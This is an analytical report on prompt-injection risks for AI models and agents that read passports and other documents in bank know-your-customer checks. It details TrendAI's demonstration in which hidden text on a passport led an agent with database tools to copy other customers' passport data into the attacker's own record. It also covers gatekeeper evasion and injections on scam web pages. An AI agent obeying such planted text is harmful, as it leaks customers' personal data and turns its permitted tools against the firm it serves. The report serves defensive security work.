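# Security risks of AI models that read identity documents in know-your-customer checks

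## How financial firms use language models to read identity documents

Financial firms are legally required to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what risk they pose. Banks carry out these checks when someone applies for an account and update them for as long as the account stays open. The checks are meant to help prevent money laundering, terrorist financing, fraud and identity theft, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The evidence usually starts with a passport or driving licence. People used to read these documents, then software that followed fixed rules did, and some firms now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In more ambitious systems, the model also uses what it has read to look up the applicant in internal systems or update a customer record. The security risk is that applicants supply the documents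 and can include text that steers the model.

Reading the passport is a small part of a know-your-customer check. Compliance staff also reconcile information from the documents across several systems, investigate signs of risk and build a record that an auditor can follow. The payments news site PYMNTS attributes the high cost of the checks to this work in *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*.

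### One application, from upload to decision

Suppose a customer opening a current account on her phone photographs the photo page of her passport and takes a selfie. In a conventional system, as described in AWS guidance for banks, one service compares the selfie with the passport portrait, and another uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the text in the image into machine-readable text. Further code then sorts that text into fields such as surname and date of birth. Passports make this fairly easy because international standards fix the layout, and two lines of characters at the foot of the photo page repeat the main fields in a set format.

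Neither step establishes that the passport is genuine. Zamir, in *Anthropic released a KYC agent*, lists the specialised tools for that, among them font analysis, hologram verification and checks of the tiny printed text that forgers find hard to copy. Liveness checks do the same job for the selfie and try to catch a deepfake or a replayed picture. (Zamir works for Sardine, a company that sells such tools.)

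If a document is missing, the system emails the applicant to ask for it. Once the file is complete, the AWS flow checks her identity against an outside register, which in the example is a US motor vehicle department. It then screens her against sanctions lists, negative press coverage and lists of politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public position makes bribery a particular concern. Software stores her details in the firm's database, and many apps show them to her to confirm. If the file raises no concerns, the firm may open the account without human review. Doubtful files go to a compliance officer.

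### What a language model adds

All of this works without a language model. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that the appeal of adding one is help with exceptions. Rules-based software handles most cases, but the bank has thousands of people dealing with the rest, such as when a licence is about to expire or a detail doesn't match.

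A document-reading model is a language model that turns a document into structured fields such as name and date of birth. Some read text that OCR has already produced, and others read the image directly. Both kinds handle more variety than OCR followed by fixed rules. KYC files vary a great deal, and nobody can write a template for every employer's letter. Anthropic's *kyc-doc-parse*, a set of written instructions for its Claude models, covers trust deeds, board resolutions, utility bills, employer letters and tax returns as well as passports. A model can also detect that something is missing from a file and draft the request for it. Argenti gives a harder example, in which the papers show that an applicant and their spouse each own part of a company, and the agent concludes that the spouse needs a separate check.

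The older pipeline records whatever characters appear in the surname position as the surname, regardless of their meaning. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the document's contents together, and its output depends on the meaning of both. This lets it interpret a letter in an unfamiliar format, but it also means that a sentence printed on a document can work as an instruction.

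Checking a model's output afterwards is of limited help when the document is a new customer's passport. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that in trade accounting a program can compare an extracted amount with the ledger. A bank has no such record for a new customer's passport. The machine-readable lines at the bottom of the passport come from the same photograph, so they are not an independent check, and an outside register, where the bank can query one, will confirm only some of the fields.

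### Agents, tools and the accounts they run under

A model that reads documents may only produce text. An agent is a language model that can also choose and carry out actions through tools, which are functions such as a database query or a request to an internal API (a programming interface to another system). To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and the values to pass. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model may call another tool.

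A common way to connect tools to a model is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. Google's *Build a Multi-agent App with MCP Toolbox for AlloyDB & ADK* describes it as a consistent way for agents to reach outside tools, services and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through this standard. A bank might put one MCP server in front of its customer database, with tools to look up and update records, and another in front of its sanctions screening service.

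Each tool call needs a login. The model uses a service account, which is a login for software, and that account's permissions limit what the model can do. In AWS's guidance on document processing, when a new document arrives, the system fetches machine credentials and uses them to discover which tools exist. The agent then selects tools according to the type of document, so even an honest applicant's upload influences which tools run. The service account also has to serve every applicant, so unless someone has narrowed its permissions, it can reach records that no single applicant could.

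### Three designs

Firms can combine these parts in many ways, but three set-ups cover most of the range. Each of them can process the same passport.

In Design A, the model has no tools and only extracts data. It receives the passport image with an instruction to extract the name, date of birth, nationality, document number and expiry date, and it returns those values in a fixed structure. Ordinary code checks that the date fields contain dates, sends the name for sanctions screening, writes the database row and shows the applicant her details. If the model misreads the passport, or the applicant manipulates the model, the immediate result is a wrong value in one application, though that value can still cause problems in any later system that relies on it.

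In Design B, the model also has database access. It reads the same passport, calls a tool to check whether the bank already has a customer with that document number, and calls another tool to insert or update the customer's row. It may then read the row back and use it to write the confirmation message. This design saves engineers from writing code to map fields to columns and handle returning customers. It also gives the model that reads an applicant's document access to other people's records.

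In Design C, an agent runs several onboarding steps through internal APIs. It extracts the fields, starts the face comparison, queries the sanctions service, creates the customer record, requests proof of address if the file lacks it, and either opens the account or sends the case to a person. The model selects which steps to run, and in what order, from those the bank's engineers have made available. Often several models share the work, with one assigning tasks to the others.

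### Published reference designs

The fullest public blueprint for Design C comes from AWS and IBM and is dated 23 April 2026 (sysdesign-wiki, *Modernizing KYC with AWS serverless solutions and agentic AI for financial services*, 2026). A supervisor agent assigns tasks to five sub-agents. For the passport above, the document agent would extract the data by OCR and examine watermarks and security features for signs of forgery, while the identity agent would check the name against watchlists through outside services. A fraud agent looks for patterns such as several applications from one internet address, and a compliance agent works out which country's rules apply. A "customer experience" agent looks for points where applicants give up and for chances to sell them more products. All five share a memory, so what one takes from the passport is available to the others. Their tools connect to the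 bank's own systems, including core banking, where an approval triggers account activation.

In this design, the supervisor approves an application automatically when confidence is above 95%, orders further verification between 75% and 95%, and sends the case to a person below 75%. The confidence scores come from the sub-agents, so whether a person reviews a case depends on models that have processed the applicant's document or worked from what another model extracted from it. AWS and IBM restrict each tool to authorised sub-agents and advise banks to carry out threat modelling, but they offer no evidence for the thresholds. They label the architecture as for reference only. Its advertised time of under five minutes, compared with the three to five days manual KYC typically takes, is a design goal.

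Anthropic's KYC screener is a more cautious template, one of ten for finance that the company released on 5 May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). It assembles files, reviews the source documents and packages difficult cases for compliance staff, according to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*. *KYC Screener Cookbook*, a third-party description in Thai, lists only a few tools: functions for opening files, searching their text and finding them by name, plus one MCP server for screening against sanctions and PEP lists. One subagent reads the documents, another applies the firm's rules, and a third writes up cases for review.

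Codedocs' *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, an outside commentary on Anthropic's code, says that in these templates the subagent that reads outsiders' documents has no MCP connection and cannot write files, and the subagent that can write files never handles those documents. The reading subagent alone is therefore Design A. The whole template is a narrow form of Design C with no customer database attached. Anthropic's instructions limit it to recommending a risk rating, and a compliance officer makes the decision.

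Anthropic invites firms to adapt its agent templates, advertises connections to their data warehouses and customer-management systems, and lets them run the agent either alongside an analyst or autonomously on a nightly schedule. Adding a connector with write access to a bank's customer records would make the agent quite different from the template.

Zamir calls the template a starting point and says it has no specialised tools for detecting forged documents or deepfakes. Sardine competes with the template, and he overstates its limits when he says it covers only individuals, since *kyc-doc-parse* lists incorporation certificates and declarations of company ownership. The tool list does support his point about forgery, and extracting the information in a passport does not establish that the passport is real.

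### What firms have announced, tested and put into use

Goldman Sachs is the best-known case. In October 2025 its executives told staff that bringing AI into client onboarding and several other areas would be a "multiyear effort", Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Argenti told CNBC that Anthropic engineers had spent six months inside the bank building agents for trade accounting and for vetting and onboarding clients. OODA Loop's summary, *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, described the work as "in the early stages", and AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work* (2026) reported that the bank had given no date for deployment. Argenti told American Banker that the agents review documents, extract the names of the people and companies in them and determine whether to ask for more, with humans overseeing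 the process.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Goldman's Marco Argenti* that by October 2026 Argenti counted 12,000 staff in the bank's first wave of AI. Goldman does not appear to have announced that the onboarding agents are in production.

Incore Bank, a Swiss bank that serves other financial firms, has completed a test of AI agents for know-your-customer checks. The IT services company Kyndryl (2026) announced the proof of concept on 31 August 2026. Several agents built on Google's Gemini models extracted and validated customer information, gathered evidence from internal systems and outside sources, and produced a risk score with a record of the reasoning. A human makes the final decision. The system would need further development before real use, according to The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC*.

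The "up to 99%" accuracy in Kyndryl's announcement is the companies' own figure, and it is narrower than the PYMNTS headline suggests. It covers extracting data from onboarding documents, not making the KYC decision. Kyndryl does not say how many documents the test covered or what counted as an error. If the figure applies to single fields, and a file has ten fields with independent errors, about one file in ten would contain a mistake. Accuracy on ordinary documents also does not show how well the model handles documents designed to mislead it.

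Banks use Claude every day. Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are customers, and PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with it and that BNY has built it into operational workflows. But processing emails is a different task from reading passports, and "operational workflows" is too vague to show whether BNY uses Claude to read identity documents.

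A more similar system is the agent that the banking-software company FIS developed with Anthropic to investigate suspected money laundering. The Paypers' *Anthropic launches finance AI agents* names BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the agent's first users. FIS and Amalgamated advertise a 98% cut in investigation time, but this is a projection. Outside banking, Amazon's compliance team uses agents that investigate possible sanctions matches and produce both a summary and a final decision, according to HKU SPACE's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening*.

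The best signs of live use in onboarding itself come from parties with a commercial interest. *The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution* (Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues, 2025) was written for the consultancy BCG, which advises banks on these projects, and it names no clients. It describes a large EU bank that has introduced a generative-AI assistant to compile and summarise customer files at onboarding, and a global bank that was then deploying automated data collection and validation across its internal databases. Another global bank was still planning a system to write to clients and ask for missing information.

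Zamir claims about 95% automation of identity verification in Sardine's own service for buying cryptocurrency. The figure comes from production, but it measures how many cases the software handled automatically, not how many it got right. In August 2026, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) of IBM still called agents that coordinate the whole onboarding process the "next phase" for banks in *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, four months after IBM and AWS had published a blueprint for such an agent.

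## Instructions hidden in an identity document

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that causes the model to follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text arrives in a document or other data.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. If the model obeys, it has treated part of the candidate's data as an instruction. In a KYC check, an applicant could hide a similar line in a passport.

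Instructions that an applicant hides in an identity document are better classed as indirect prompt injection than direct, because she can write to the model only through the document she uploads, and the bank runs the model for its own purposes. The case still fits the usual categories awkwardly, since *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls an injection direct when the attacker is the person using the application, and the applicant does use the bank's app.

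### One sequence, with no enforced boundary

A bank's engineers might write a prompt asking for the main fields on a passport. Their software joins the prompt to the contents of the passport and sends both to the model as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text or image in numerical form. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The passport's tokens must affect the output for the model to return the applicant's name, but nothing in the calculation limits their effect to supplying names and dates.

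Developers mark the source of each part of the sequence by putting tags around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any data that tools return. AI companies also train their models to favour the operator when instructions conflict. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the tags as conventions and the operator's priority as a training objective. Training makes a model more likely to put the operator first, but it doesn't build a separation between instructions and data.

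The tags can fail because they aren't the only thing a model uses to identify who wrote a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that how much a model confuses a passage's source predicts whether an attack will succeed. In one of its tests, text that imitated a model's reasoning got three models to comply with requests that had no other justification.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents instructions and data in the same numerical space without an enforced separation. The paper compares such models to conventional computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers exploited that arrangement too, and engineers needed protections in the hardware, the running system and the programming language to contain the problem.

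The proof rules out perfect prevention, but a model could still resist nearly every attempt, and the proof doesn't apply to a system that enforces a separation between instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several possible ways to do this, including blocks of data that the model can't treat as instructions, or a separate program that decides which content may authorise an action. For now, the survey describes tags and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary.

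### The difference from SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Software sends commands to many databases in SQL, a language that uses the apostrophe to mark where a value ends. If a web form asks for a surname and careless code pastes the answer straight into a command, the apostrophe in O'Brien can break the command. An attacker exploits the same flaw by ending the value early and adding another command.

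Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the value separately. The database never treats the value as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection well will assume that prompt injection can be fully fixed too.

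A bank can be protected against SQL injection and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. In Design B, where the model has database access, the tool that updates customer records may use parameterised queries throughout, so no text from a passport can become an SQL command. But if text on the passport leads the model to give that tool the wrong customer number, the command and its value are still valid, and the database updates the wrong record.

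### Two routes from the page to the model

An instruction on a document can reach the model through OCR or through the image itself.

OCR often gives the model plain text without its original size, colour or position, so a line from the margin looks much like the printed surname. The model receives that line if the software between OCR and the model passes on text from the whole page, but not if it passes on only the text in the surname box.

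A model that accepts images receives the photograph directly, so the attacker's words may never exist as ordinary text outside the model. A program that searches incoming text for suspicious phrases would then have nothing to search.

Models can follow instructions that they see through a camera. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions on everyday objects such as posters and paper signs. They tested ten models on planning, navigation and answering questions about scenes. The attacker had no access to the model's internals and didn't know what the user would ask. On a ground vehicle with a camera, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, despite changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur.

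Ling and colleagues did not test identity documents, which differ in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. An applicant can guess what the bank will ask its model about her passport, whereas their attacker could not guess a stranger's question. But a passport page is small and crowded, and the bank instructs the model to look for particular fields.

"Hidden" text is text that a person is unlikely to notice. It may be faint, tiny, or placed where nobody looks, and some file formats can hold text that never appears on screen. But in a fully automated check, there may be no person to hide it from. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a study of injected instructions on live websites by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the most common method of delivery was plain visible text, at 37.8%. One gambling site put its instruction in the page footer.

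### Forgeries and the other "injection attack"

Specialists in identity fraud already use the word "injection" for a different kind of attack. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an injection attack as one in which an attacker feeds untrusted biometric information or media into a program or process. One of its examples is a falsified image of identity evidence. The attacker bypasses the camera and sends the false image directly to the software.

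NIST uses the term "presentation attack" for attempts to interfere with a biometric system at the point of capture, such as holding up a photograph of someone else's face to the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, also uses it for showing a camera or scanner a forged, altered or printed document, or one displayed on a screen.

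Both terms describe where false material enters the system, while prompt injection describes what text does to the model that reads it. An applicant could deliver the same instruction by holding a doctored passport up to the camera or by uploading a doctored file.

Das and colleagues add a third kind of attack to those two, in which AI generates the document. They then sort forgeries into four classes by the skill and tools they need:

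- Opportunistic forgeries use basic editing, a printout or a picture on a screen.
- Structure-preserving forgeries move portraits or text between documents of the same type, and they need some knowledge of the template.
- AI-assisted forgeries change part of a document, such as the face or a text field, with a generative model.
- Fully generated forgeries have no genuine document underneath.

Fully generated forgeries can be cheap. Das and colleagues cite OnlyFake, an underground service that sold photorealistic fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000.

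None of these classes covers text addressed to the model reading the document, partly because of how the survey selected papers. Das and colleagues searched for terms such as "presentation attack detection" and "document forgery" and excluded papers on OCR and information extraction that had no forgery or security component. They kept 53 publications from 1,668 records. Most research on document-reading models, where prompt injection is a familiar concern, falls outside that set.

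NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists seven threats to identity checks, including falsified evidence, stolen identities and fake video, but doesn't include instructions to the software that reads the evidence. NIST says this part of its guidance doesn't treat AI as a separate type of threat. It focuses on how attackers might use AI, for example to forge a document, and omits attacks on a firm's own AI.

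### How well models detect forgeries

Some firms may ask a document-reading model whether a passport looks genuine while it extracts the fields. Das and colleagues tested how reliable this judgment is when nobody is trying to steer the model. They made 140 fake identity cards with AI editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 images. They then ran nine models on these and 136 images of genuine documents.

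Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the fakes and rejected 3% of the genuine documents. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted fewer fakes, 24%, but rejected 18% of the genuine documents. When the researchers made the threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of them. (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini both accepted 37% of the fakes. Their scores on the fakes also have the same average and spread, so one of those entries may be a copying error.)

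The test is limited because four photographs of the same card are not independent samples, and because newer models already existed when the researchers queried these in June 2026. Current models may do better. Still, a bank that relied on one of the tested models alone would have had to accept many fakes or turn away many real customers.

### Hard cases

An applicant could photograph her own valid passport beside a slip printed with instructions for how the reading system should answer. This is prompt injection without forgery, so the passport would correctly pass checks on its fonts, hologram or chip.

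If she sticks the slip onto the page, she has altered a genuine document. If she adds the line with image-editing software and uploads the result, she has also carried out what the identity industry calls an injection attack. A forgery detector might catch her, and researchers have built detectors for stickers and overlays that cover parts of a document. Small text edits are harder to find. In a 2025 competition that Das and colleagues describe, 26 teams tried to detect digital changes to identity documents. None of their systems could handle small text edits whose edges the forger had blended into the background, and their scores for locating those edits were close to zero.

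When a forgery is perfect and has no added text, the model correctly reads the false name and returns it, as the bank asked. Defences against prompt injection would not help, because the document contains no instructions to the model.

A forged document and a hidden instruction can leave the same entry in the bank's database. Say a 16-year-old wants an adult's account. A forged passport with 2004 as the year of birth would lead the model to return 2004. Her real passport, which says 2010, could lead to the same result if she added an instruction to it and the model followed it. An investigator with only the customer record would need the original image to tell which had happened.

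An applicant has more room to hide instructions in a forged document than in a real one. The authority that issues a real passport decides what goes in its fields, so the holder can only add to it. On a forged passport, or an employer's letter she has typed herself, the applicant chooses every word, so she can put the instruction inside a field that the bank has asked the model to extract.

Genuine information on a document can also cause errors. A form may treat the surname Null as an empty field, and a model might make a similar mistake or "correct" an unusual place name. These are misreadings, because nobody planted the text to steer the model. A document can also contain a legitimate instruction, such as a line telling the holder that a passport is valid only once they have signed it. A system that rejected every document containing a command would therefore reject some honest applicants.

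A false statement can be harder to classify than a command. "Compliance has already approved this applicant" is not phrased as a command, but its only purpose on a passport would be to change the model's verdict, so it makes sense to count it as prompt injection. A false date of birth in the date-of-birth field, by contrast, is ordinary false data.

If the model reads the planted text and ignores it, the applicant has attempted an injection and failed. Anyone counting attacks has to decide whether to include these failed attempts.

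### Changing the answer without access to tools

An attacker may want to change the model's answer or make it use a tool. Changing the answer requires no access to the bank's internal systems, so Design A is exposed even though its model can only return fields. The applicant might want a different year of birth, a later expiry date or a version of her name that won't match a sanctions list. If the model also judges whether the passport looks genuine, she would want a positive result. She might also try to raise the confidence score, since a score above 95% leads to automatic approval in the onboarding blueprint from AWS and IBM.

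The model returns dates of birth all the time, so a hidden instruction to return a false one closely resembles its normal work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that when an injected request matches what the model would normally do, getting the text in front of the model may be enough for the attack to work. The attacker doesn't have to overcome safety training, because returning a date of birth is harmless in itself. Code that only checks whether the field contains a date will accept the false one.

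The operator of a scam page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 appears to have had the same aim. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to inject instructions into an AI system that reviews advertisements. The injected text told the system to approve the advertisement, claiming that a compliance team had already validated it. The operator hid the text in several ways and labelled them by layer, apparently so that one would get through if filters caught the others.

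Like a KYC model, an AI advertisement reviewer judges material from someone who profits if the verdict is favourable. Unit 42's headline describes the first real-world "bypass" of such a reviewer, but Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case in which the method worked against a deployed one, so the page is evidence only that someone tried. Hiding text is also easier in a web page's code than in a photograph, although applicants who can upload files have more ways to do this than those who must use a camera.

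Unit 42 found other attempts to influence a model's judgement. One personal website included an instruction for AI recruiters to rate its owner "extremely qualified", and a spa's page included one to write a glowing review with no criticism. Of the injected instructions it found, 9.5% were meant to get past AI content moderation, 28.6% to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect such pages. The figures also come from websites, so they don't measure how often bank applicants try the same thing.

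A bank might respond by having a small, cheap model check each document before the main model reads it. *PuzzleMask* (2026), a study by researchers at the security company Check Point, tested a way around such checks. The researchers hid a short command in ordinary-looking prose, without odd characters or encoding. They expected that a quick check would pass the text as harmless, while a stronger model with more time would find the command. They made 23 disguised prompts from three commands that the checking models blocked when written plainly.

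Four small models acted as gatekeepers. Three saw all 23 prompts and the fourth saw five, and they classified every prompt they saw as safe. The researchers then gave 18 of the prompts to GPT-5, which was set to high reasoning and could run code. It recovered the hidden command and acted on it in 17 of the 18 trials. Because there were so few trials, the estimated range for the true rate is wide, from 74% to almost 100%.

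The gatekeepers resemble a Design A model that returns only a verdict, and their verdicts were wrong every time. They failed to detect the hidden command, but only GPT-5 followed it. Strictly speaking, the attack was therefore a prompt injection on GPT-5 and an evasion attack on the gatekeepers.

Three of the four gatekeepers dated from 2024, and the attack always failed against Anthropic's Opus-class models, whose built-in classifier ended the conversation when it detected a disguised prompt. GPT-4o mini caught all 23 prompts after the researchers added one sentence to its policy describing the kind of phrase that gave them away. They expected that sentence to cause some false alarms.

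This technique would probably work poorly on a passport. In every successful trial, GPT-5 needed more than a minute of reasoning and several runs of code, and a model that only extracts fields may not have the time or tools for that. A passport also has little space for a long passage, though a trust deed or an employer's letter has plenty. The result is more useful as a warning about screening, because a document that a small model labels "safe" may still contain instructions.

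There is little direct evidence from KYC. Unit 42 studied websites, Check Point used plain text prompts, and Ling and colleagues used scenes viewed through a camera. No financial firm appears to have publicly reported that an applicant used hidden text to change the result of a real check. It is reasonable to expect the weakness to carry over, because document-reading models also receive instructions and data in one sequence, but these studies don't show how often an attack on a particular bank's system would succeed.

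### Making the model use a tool

In Designs B and C, an injected instruction can also make the model call a tool. A tool call is text that the model outputs, like a date of birth, but the bank's software carries it out with the permissions of the model's service account.

David C compares this attack to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act for them. An applicant cannot search the bank's customer table, but the model handling her application may be able to, and she can influence the model through her passport. The privilege gap is the difference between her permissions and the model's. David C advises treating the model's tools as if the bank had given the attacker direct access to them.

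Such an attack doesn't require malware or a stolen password. When the security company TrendAI demonstrated one with a passport on a purpose-built laboratory system, the agent used only the tools its designers had approved (*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*).

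## The 2026 passport demonstration

Sean Park, a principal threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, presented the passport attack on 3 March 2026 at [un]prompted, an AI security conference in San Francisco. According to *[un]prompted Conference* (2026), a catalogue of the programme, Park showed how instructions in a document could make a KYC agent read and write other customers' records.

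He then described the work in a three-part series, *Pwning Agentic AI*, which TrendAI published between May and August 2026. The passport demonstration is the last of three cases in Part II, which came out on 16 July. The other two involve agents that read customer-support tickets.

Park's author page, TrendAI's *Sean Park*, lists an earlier article, from May 2025, on instructions in images and documents that make AI agents leak data. The passport work adds a complete example, from upload to leak, in a system modelled on a KYC check, and a larger test on 13 models.

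### The test system

Park's team built a small version of a bank's document pipeline. A customer uploads a passport image through a web page. OCR turns the image into text, which the system saves in a database. A language model then extracts the name, date of birth, document number, nationality, expiry date and a few other fields from the saved text. TrendAI says that the OCR step can use a conventional engine or a vision model, but the language model receives only text either way.

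The extraction agent was Claude Code, an Anthropic product that programmers normally use to write software but that can also follow other written instructions and call tools. The team connected it through an MCP server to SQLite, a lightweight database that keeps all its tables in one file. The two support-ticket cases used PostgreSQL, a larger database system that many companies run. Park switched to SQLite to show that the weakness doesn't depend on one product. The web side ran on FastAPI, a common Python framework for web services, according to Trend Micro's *TrendAI at [un]prompted 2026* (2026).

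Two parts of the agent's written instructions matter for the attack. One lists the exact fields to extract, including "authority", the office that issued the passport. On a US passport this is the Department of State. The other tells the agent to insert the results into a table of customer passports, which it does directly through the MCP server. No code checks the values before they are inserted.

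Finally, a web page displays the fields from the customer's record for her to confirm, as compliance rules require. The whole setup is a clear example of Design B.

### How the passport leaked other customers' records

The attacker starts by adding text to a passport image. A person glancing at the page would be unlikely to notice the text, but the team designed it to remain readable by OCR. TrendAI published one of the texts that worked. It was written as an internal note about an unfinished processing step, with a routine-sounding request for details from other people's passports. It did not tell the model to ignore its instructions, mention a database query or name a tool.

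The attacker uploads the image through the ordinary web page. OCR copies the hidden text along with the real fields, and the system saves all of it as the passport's contents.

The agent then reads the saved text as it normally would, finds the note among the names and dates, and treats it as part of the task. It queries the passport table and retrieves other customers' recent records. When it writes the attacker's record, it puts those customers' details in the authority field.

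The confirmation page then displays every field in the attacker's record, and the attacker can read other people's passport details where the name of the issuing office should be.

The attacker needed very little knowledge of the system. The agent worked out which tool would fetch the records, and TrendAI attributes the attack's portability to this ability. A less capable model might have needed exact commands, which outsiders could write only if they knew the names of the bank's tools and tables. The attacker's text had to refer to the authority field, but that field is printed on passports, and anyone who had used the service once would have seen it on the confirmation page.

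Every part of the system worked as designed. OCR copied the text accurately, the database answered a permitted query, and the page showed a customer her own record. Park calls this kind of attack "return-to-tool", which *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* defines as indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the party it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which attackers who can't run their own code on a machine string together fragments of code already on it. In Park's version, the approved tools are the fragments and the hidden text strings them together.

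### Where the data went

Some accounts of the demonstration describe a different attack. Bulatov writes in *KYC in the age of LLMs* that the injected text made the system run a query and send the results to "an external endpoint", and that the attacker received all the stored personal data. He is chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells software for scanning identity documents without a language model. In *This news could be a cold shower for those who rushed to*, SztupY (2026) reposted a LinkedIn post with a similar version, in which the agent looks up customers with large balances and forwards their records to an upload address.

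TrendAI's own report contains none of this. The agent copied passport details from one part of the database to another, and the attacker read them on the service's confirmation page. Trend Micro also says in its recap of the talk that the records leaked into the verification page. The published text contained a request for recent passports and didn't mention balances.

Banks often stop internal servers from contacting unknown outside addresses. That would block the attack Bulatov describes but not the one TrendAI carried out, because the stolen data travelled over the same connection as any customer's confirmation page. Claude Code can run commands on the computer where it is installed unless its operator prevents this, so an agent like this one might also be able to send data to an outside address, though TrendAI doesn't report trying it.

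### Why a fixed list of fields did not prevent the leak

The agent had a fixed list of fields to fill in, and it might seem that a model limited to such a list could do little harm. Trend Micro says that documents can carry attacks even when strict schemas guard the system. (A schema is a definition of which fields a record contains.)

A list of fields controls the format of the finished record but has no effect on what the agent does before writing it. In this case, the agent had already read other customers' rows before it wrote the record. The attacker's record also broke no rules. It had all the right fields and no extra ones, and the authority field holds free text, so names and passport numbers are as acceptable there as "Department of State".

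A stricter check on the values would have stopped this particular leak. The system could have compared the authority field with a list of known issuing offices, or rejected anything longer than, say, 60 characters. The check would need to run in ordinary code, outside the agent's control. A length limit declared in the table would not have helped, because SQLite, unlike PostgreSQL, ignores declared lengths for text columns.

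The attacker could then use another field. Name fields have to accept free text, and a tight length limit would reject some honest applicants. Even a field that accepts only dates could leak a small amount of data, such as another customer's date of birth. Value checks reduce how much data can leak through each record, but the agent can still read everyone's data.

Simonchik (2026), in *The New KYC Threat Model*, also argues that checking against a schema doesn't solve the problem, because the model receives the document's data and any hidden instructions together. He places the attack between OCR and the agent, well before the final decision on the application, the stage where banks have concentrated many of their controls. Simonchik works for Incode, an identity verification company that sells its own defences against document fraud.

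### The privilege gap as root cause

TrendAI says the root cause is the privilege gap, not the prompt injection itself. In its test system, the customer can upload a document and view the fields in her own record, but the agent can query any table, read any customer's record and write to any field.

The same passport would do far less damage in Design A, because a model without tools cannot fetch other customers' details. At worst, the model might put nonsense in the attacker's own authority field.

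Ordinary software has this gap too, so the gap alone does not explain the risk. When a customer checks her balance online, the program that fetches it often uses a database account that can read everyone's balance. This is usually safe because a programmer wrote the query in advance and tied it to the logged-in customer. Nothing she types or uploads should change whose balance the program fetches. In Park's system, the agent decides what to query after reading the customer's document, so the customer can influence that decision.

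The leak therefore needed both the gap and a model that an applicant could steer. TrendAI has a practical reason to emphasise the gap, since it argues that no model can close it reliably. If banks can't count on a model to ignore every hidden instruction, as David C and others argue, they can still control the agent's permissions. I think this is the right place for a bank to put its effort, even if "root cause" is a little strong as a description of what happened.

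Ordinary table permissions would not have prevented the attack, because the agent needs to read the passport table to do its job, and permission to read a table normally covers every row. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* argues that if a rule had limited the agent to the current customer's rows, the same query would have returned only the attacker's own record. That follows from how such rules work, though TrendAI doesn't report repeating the attack with one in place.

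### The test on 13 models

One successful passport shows that the attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would work. A model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, and an update can make a working text fail. Park's team therefore automated the search. A main agent directed several sub-agents to write varied candidate texts, and the team kept its requests to them vague so that the models' safety training wouldn't lead them to refuse. The team tried each of the resulting 200 texts on 13 models, 2,600 runs in total, and used isolated containers to keep the runs separate.

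Park says the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For most of these companies, at least one model fully or partially leaked data in response to at least one text.

This is a weak statement. If "most" of four companies means three, then three leaks in 2,600 runs (about 0.1%) would be enough to make it true, but it would also be true if most of the runs had leaked. TrendAI published a chart of full and partial successes for each model and text, but didn't give totals or an attack success rate, either overall or for any model. TrendAI says the chart is meant to show breadth, not to rank the models, and that the numbers will change with each new release.

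Part III of the series says that several texts worked across multiple models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It doesn't mention DeepSeek, and TrendAI doesn't explain whether DeepSeek's models resisted the attack, failed to complete the steps, or were left out of the sentence. Part I calls the attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models", which suggests that all 13 leaked, but the more detailed account in Part II supports only the claim that the team tested 13.

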